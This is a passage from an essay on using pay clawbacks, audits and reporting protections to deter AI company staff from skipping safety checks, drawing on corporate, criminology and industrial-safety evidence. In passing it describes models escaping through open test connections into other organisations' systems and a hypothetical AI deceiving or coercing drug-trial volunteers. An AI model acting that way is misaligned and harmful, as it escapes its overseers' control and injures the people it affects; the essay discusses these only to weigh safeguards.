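Less encouragingly, the bank's board looked into executives' pay only when the scandal became national news, although it had grounds to do so long before. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the sales pressure and the false accounts in December 2013, and Los Angeles had sued the bank in May 2015. An AI company's board might likewise ignore a pattern of skipped checks until one led to a public disaster.

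Wells Fargo had been much quicker to punish junior staff. It dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for opening false accounts and similar practices. This was in effect a frequently used conduct trigger, yet the practice continued because managers kept the sales targets. Employees risked dismissal for missing those targets honestly as well as for being caught cheating. If an engineer believes that delaying a launch will end her career, she gains far more than $20,000 by skipping a check. Even the threat of losing her whole $4 million might not outweigh that gain, so her company would do better to change the deadline.

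### The Justice Department's experiment

Boards might enforce clawbacks more often if their companies gained more from it. In March 2023, the criminal division of the US Justice Department began a three-year pilot scheme that rewards companies for recovering pay. When a company settles a criminal case, the department reduces its fine by whatever pay the company recovers from the wrongdoers. The company also keeps the money, so it gains two dollars for every dollar it recovers. A company that tries in good faith and fails can still get a reduction of up to 25% of the amount it sought. Companies that settle must also build compliance with the law into their bonus schemes.

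In two early settlements, companies got only small penalty reductions for withholding bonuses. The chemicals company Albemarle, which settled a bribery case in September 2023, got $763,453 off, and the software company SAP got $109,141 off in January 2024. Each reduction was less than half a percent of the company's total payment, which exceeded $200 million in both cases. Both companies had withheld unpaid bonuses, as Wells Fargo mostly did, rather than reclaiming bonuses already paid.

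The sums are too small to show that conduct improved, but the design is worth copying. It directly addresses boards' reluctance to sue their own staff, and a regulator could offer an AI company the same bargain after a safety breach. It wouldn't help with lapses that never lead to a fine, including nearly all skipped checks.

### Why the chance of getting caught matters more

Criminologists have studied a similar question for much longer. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on what discourages crime and concluded that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. But he added that almost all the good evidence is about the chance of getting caught, and that much less is known about the chance of being punished once caught.

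In the deterrence condition used so far, certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable. If the company cancels pay in 70% of the cases it finds, catching 90% of skipped checks and taking $91,000 should deter the engineer as much as catching 2% and taking $4.1 million. Nagin's conclusion suggests the first scheme would work much better. People who break rules often assume that nobody will notice, so they may give little thought to the penalty. A panel may also be more willing to impose the smaller penalty.

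An AI company with a budget for deterrence should probably spend it on tamper-proof logs and frequent audits before putting more pay at risk. Once the company can reliably catch people, it also has a wide choice of penalties, since losing part of this year's bonus next month might deter an engineer as well as losing a larger sum in four years.

Quick and certain punishment doesn't always work. Judges in Hawaii sent people on probation to jail for a few days, almost immediately, whenever they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a randomised trial, these people were less than half as likely as others to be arrested again within a year. When researchers later tested the approach on about 1,500 people at four sites on the American mainland, it made no clear difference to arrests. The success in Hawaii may have depended on the people running the programme.

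Street crime is also very different from work in a laboratory. A closer comparison is a field experiment by Nagin and three economists, *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), at a company whose callers asked for donations by phone. Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so some reported pledges that nobody had made. The company rang back a sample of donors to check. When the researchers secretly reduced the number of false pledges that the company appeared to catch, a substantial share of the callers cheated more. Many others didn't, though they could have. Those who cheated more were more likely to think that their employer didn't treat them well.

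### From executives to engineers

The callers were ordinary staff who could gain a little personally by cutting a corner, and their employer could detect it by checking. That makes them more like the engineer than a chief executive is. The experiment suggests that audits would change what some engineers do, that many would run their checks even without audits, and that a company could lose part of the benefit by treating people unfairly. But the callers had low-paid jobs and far less to lose than the engineer does, and the study tested monitoring rather than the loss of pay already earned.

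The accounting studies apply less well to AI. A listed company must have its accounts audited every year, and Chan's team found that misstatements took about 15 months on average to come to light. An AI company's safety checks are not routinely audited in this way, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A company that copied the clawback without regular audits would leave out much of what makes it work. Accountants also largely agree on what counts as a material error, whereas AI researchers still disagree about which checks are necessary.

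Executives are also more exposed to publicity than engineers. When a company reclaims a finance chief's bonus, newspapers may report it and other boards may hesitate to hire her. An engineer might lose her award without anyone outside the company knowing, and a rival that needed her skills might hire her even if it knew. If fear of embarrassment explains part of the fall in restatements, the same clawback clause would deter an engineer less than it deters an executive.

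One reason an engineer might respond more than an executive to the threat of clawback is that her breach would be easier to prove. An executive accused of inflating profits can afford lawyers to argue for years over an accounting judgement. Whether an engineer ran a particular check is much easier to establish, if the company kept the log. Boards' infrequent use of clawbacks against executives may therefore understate how often a company would enforce a clear rule against an engineer. Wells Fargo, for example, dismissed thousands of branch staff before it took any pay from its chief executive.

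## Does deterring ordinary lapses make a catastrophe less likely?

Audits and a moderate forfeiture might get the engineer to isolate her tests. Society wants her to do that mostly because of the 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. Nobody can make her pay for a catastrophe, but that isn't necessary if catastrophes result from the same failures as small incidents, because deterring those failures guards against both. A model that escapes through an open connection might break into one company's systems or do something far worse, and the same check prevents both. Someone who gets past weak security to steal a trivial file could have taken a model's weights by the same route. A company that takes weeks to report a minor break-in would probably be slow to report a serious one too.

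The benefit could be even larger if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. For example, it might happen only if one person leaves a test connected and another ignores the alert. If those lapses are independent, penalties that halve the chance of each would cut the chance of both happening by three quarters.

Other catastrophes wouldn't involve an ordinary lapse. Staff might do every required check and still release a model with a dangerous tendency that no known test reveals. Or the directors might knowingly accept a risk that turns out badly.

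### How much of the risk runs through ordinary lapses

Suppose the engineer's company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which makes the expected harm $1 billion a year. Penalties halve the number of ordinary lapses, and the risk that comes from them halves too. The benefit depends on how large that part of the risk was to begin with:

| Share of risk from ordinary lapses | Fall in total risk | Expected harm avoided per year | Rise in other risks that would cancel the benefit |
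|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | $300 million | 75% |
| 30% | 15% | $150 million | 21% |
| 5% | 2.5% | $25 million | 2.6% |

If the audits and the extra pay that staff demand cost $50 million a year, the scheme is well worth the money at 60% but a waste at 5%.

The last column matters more because penalties can shift attention away from whatever they don't cover. Executives subject to clawback, for example, moved from accounting tricks to spending cuts. At 60%, the scheme could still make a catastrophe less likely even if a lot of attention shifted. At 5%, it might make one more likely if documenting their checks left staff slightly less time to look for unfamiliar dangers.

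Nobody knows what share of catastrophes would start with ordinary lapses. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the share isn't negligible, since open test connections and a misjudged alert helped models get into other organisations' systems. But people noticed and survived those failures, and the worst failures may start differently.

### Weil's argument for companies

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a version of this argument for companies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes survivable harm that could have been far worse.

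His example is a system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. If deploying the system had created a 1 in a million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe damages equal to a millionth of the harm of extinction, divided among such cases.

Weil gives a formula for each victim's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

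S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive damages for one victim, and N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the company should have expected from harms that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

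The engineer's skipped check adds $100 million to N. Suppose it also adds a 2% chance of a break-in that costs another company $5 million, and that there are no other compensable harms. CT is then $100,000. The victim's loss is 50 times CT, so the punitive damages are 50 times the $100 million, or $5 billion. The company has a 2% chance of paying them, so its expected bill is $100 million, which equals the check's value to society. Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $5 million, which would reduce the damages to $100 million and the expected bill to $2 million, far too little for his purpose.

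A company worth $500 billion could pay $5 billion. The engineer couldn't, but she doesn't need to face anything like that sum, because the threat only has to outweigh her $20,000 gain. So the useful part of Weil's idea for individual pay is to penalise survivable accidents in place of unsurvivable ones. A conduct trigger goes further by penalising the breach before even a small accident has happened.

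His way of setting the amount works less well for deferred pay, because punitive damages grow with the catastrophic risk while her pay at risk stays at $4 million. A company could partly make up for this by auditing most often for the lapses most closely linked to a catastrophe and penalising them most heavily.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four objections to Weil's proposal. The proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Harms that accompany catastrophic risks might be hard to find. Courts' estimates of those risks would vary widely. The signal to companies would be so indirect that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than safety. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and that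 no court has based them on harm that didn't happen.

A pay contract avoids most of these problems because the company names the duty in advance and no jury has to put a price on extinction. But someone still has to decide which lapses are linked to catastrophes. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that every programme for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of this kind, at least implicitly. Pay contracts do too, since a company that chooses to audit test isolation rather than something else is guessing where catastrophes come from.

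Weil also worries that, under his own proposal, companies might "iron out all the practically compensable cases" without making a catastrophe less likely, as he told the AXRP podcast in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). His formula discourages this up to a point, because a company that reduces only the small harms still owes the same expected punitive damages. But if it eliminates the small harms completely, nobody can sue and it owes nothing. Replying to a reader, he accepted that his approach can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them. Pay at risk has the same limit. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no lawsuit beforehand and perhaps no lapse for an audit to find.

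### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

Specialists in industrial safety have argued about this for decades. In 1931, H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. This ratio became known as the safety triangle, and many safety managers took it to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportionate number of serious ones.

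Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls this a myth. He couldn't find Heinrich's original data. He also noticed that Heinrich wrote in his first edition that all 330 accidents had the same cause, but in later editions called them "similar" and then added that they involved the same person, without explaining the changes. Heinrich counted almost any injury that needed more than first aid as "major", so his ratio is weak evidence about deaths. Manuele also cites American insurance figures for 1999 and 2003, in which workplace injury claims over $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000. Because the large claims still fell, these figures count against a proportional link but don't rule out a weaker one.

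Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues found no discernible association between deaths and the rate of recordable injuries in 17 years of data (*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, 2020). Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents, and that working on the minor ones distracts people from the greatest dangers.

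Data from American mines give the triangle more support. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether one year's incidents predicted a death at the same mine the next year. The odds of a death were 6.6 times as high for each permanently disabling injury, and 8% higher for each reported incident in which nobody was hurt. Larger mines have more incidents and more deaths, so the researchers then adjusted for hours worked and for other types of incident. The increases shrank to 37% and 2%, and less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths.

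The injury-free incidents that predicted deaths were serious. Mines have to report unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than half an hour and failures of hoisting equipment, any of which could easily kill someone. Manuele allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as a moving vehicle or live electricity. So the two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since both could accept that a collapsed roof is better evidence about the risk of death than a sprained ankle.

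In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its refineries were being run safely, an independent panel found, according to CBS News. The panel's report also alleged that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its American refineries, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*.

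At an AI company, a late training certificate is a minor lapse, like the sprained ankle, while a hacking test in which the model gets online is a serious failure, like the collapsed roof. The engineer's check is meant to prevent the second kind of event, so deterring her from skipping it probably reduces the risk of a catastrophe. But if a company penalised every breach equally, its figures might improve mainly because people filed their certificates on time.

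However, the mining study doesn't show that penalties would save lives. A mine with weak roof supports will have more roof falls and more deaths, and better supports would reduce both, but fining the miners would not.

Manuele thinks that decisions made above the workers' level are the main causes of most accidents. In one of his cases, managers refused to replace a failing gas alarm and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Employees were supposed to test for gas before entering an enclosed area, but supervisors let them skip the test. One employee skipped it and died. A threat to his pay would have added little, since he was already risking his life, but putting the managers' pay at risk might have done more.

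### Why people hide near misses

Heavier penalties make people more careful, but they also make people more likely to hide their mistakes, which can deprive a company of warnings it needs. Suppose the engineer realises after a test that she left the connection open, although the model never used it. Under the conduct trigger described earlier, she would forfeit $272,000 if the company acted. Her expected loss is about $67,000 if she reports the mistake and $20,000 if she says nothing, because an audit would find it only 30% of the time. If the forfeiture were $1 million, keeping quiet would reduce her expected loss by about $170,000 instead of $47,000.

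Penalties could leave the company with fewer lapses but much less knowledge of where they are. If staff used to make 100 mistakes a year and report 80 of them, penalties might halve the mistakes but end the reporting. If audits then found only 15 of the remaining 50, the company might miss a pattern that was obvious from the 80 reports.

SHP's *Safety metrics* reports the complaint that companies use injury rates to assign blame and reward managers, and that under-reporting and manipulation distort the figures. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2007), staff at BP lacked a "positive, trusting, and open environment".

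Aviation's well-known answer is to share warnings from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings.

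Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, although it can still record a violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone with another recent violation.

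An AI company could distinguish between mistakes and deliberate breaches in the same way. But pilots have a stronger reason than most engineers to want hazards known, because they are on the plane. AI companies would also worry about revealing trade secrets or giving evidence to people who might sue them, so an outside body would need strict confidentiality rules.

### Using the threat against critics

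A company can use pay at risk to keep people quiet as well as to make them careful. Under OpenAI exit terms that came to light in 2024, departing employees had to accept nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses or risk losing all their vested equity, according to The Hindu. Sam Altman said that the company had never carried out the threat and that he hadn't known about it.

Even a threat that the company never carries out can stop an engineer from raising a concern. She gains $20,000 by skipping the check, but she usually gains no money by criticising her employer. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that speaking out would cost her $4 million, her expected loss is $40,000 before any discounting. A threat much too weak to prevent a profitable lapse can therefore still keep her from speaking out.

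The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show how hard it can be to tell enforcement from retaliation. Two of the three fired researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say OpenAI told them they were fired for their dealings with outside safety groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni denies sharing any company intellectual property. The three also warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

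OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for their views. According to KJZZ, it told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said in an internal memo that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

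Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complains that OpenAI has repeated its accusation without giving further evidence, but all three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Colleagues who are just as unsure may still decide it is safer to say less.

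Their silence would be especially harmful if most catastrophic risk lay outside ordinary lapses, because staff reports are one of the few ways a company learns about dangers that aren't on any checklist. In the 5% case, a 2.6% rise in those other risks would cancel the penalties' entire benefit.

The contract could say that raising a safety concern with the board, a regulator or an approved outside evaluator is never grounds for cancelling pay. The company would have to give written reasons for any cancellation. To cancel someone's pay soon after she had raised a concern, it would have to convince an outside panel that it would have treated anyone else the same way. It could still penalise someone who leaked model weights.

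These protections would leave a large gap unless they also covered dismissal, because people who are dismissed already lose their unvested shares. A clawback scheme with a strong panel might even leave critics safer than they are today, provided the panel could restore shares lost through unfair dismissal.

### Protecting people who report themselves

A company could discourage concealment by protecting the pay of anyone who promptly reports her own lapse and taking pay only from people who hide one. An engineer who finds that she left a model connected to the internet would then have good reason to report it, and the company could check what the model did while it was online.

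But full protection would let her skip the check on purpose, collect her $20,000 and report herself the next day. The company could prevent this by protecting only honest mistakes, as in aviation, but it would have to work out which mistakes were honest. It could also make her redo the check and give up any bonus for finishing on time, although by then the test might already have done harm.

A third possibility is a smaller penalty for people who report their own lapses. Reporting makes discovery certain, so with the same 70% chance that the company acts and the same discounting as before, a forfeiture of $82,000 is enough to offset her $20,000 gain. If she would forfeit $400,000 for a hidden lapse that was discovered, her expected loss from hiding it is about $29,000, compared with $20,000 from reporting it, so she does better to report. And since reporting wipes out her gain, she has no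 reason to skip the check.

This still depends on audits. To deter an engineer from hiding a lapse, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $273,000 if the company finds 30% of hidden lapses, $820,000 if it finds 10%, and $4.1 million, more than she has at risk, if it finds 2%. An honest but forgetful engineer would also lose $82,000 for reporting a lapse, so the company might waive the penalty for a first mistake.

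The company would have to prove that someone had concealed a lapse and not merely failed to notice it. A false sign-off is good evidence of concealment, but a misread alert isn't. Some staff might protect themselves by reporting every small doubt, and the serious reports could get lost among them. The protection for people who report lapses would also have to hold if a reported lapse later led to a disaster. The company would then be under great pressure to break its promise, and an engineer who expected it to do so would keep quiet from the start.

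Staff at OpenAI may already doubt such promises. Jasmine Wang, the third dismissed researcher, says she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch. OpenAI says the three broke its policies more than once, so it may have had other reasons for firing her. But colleagues who believe Wang's account have little reason to report their own mistakes to the company. They might be more willing to report them to an outside body that, like NASA, has no power over their jobs or pay.
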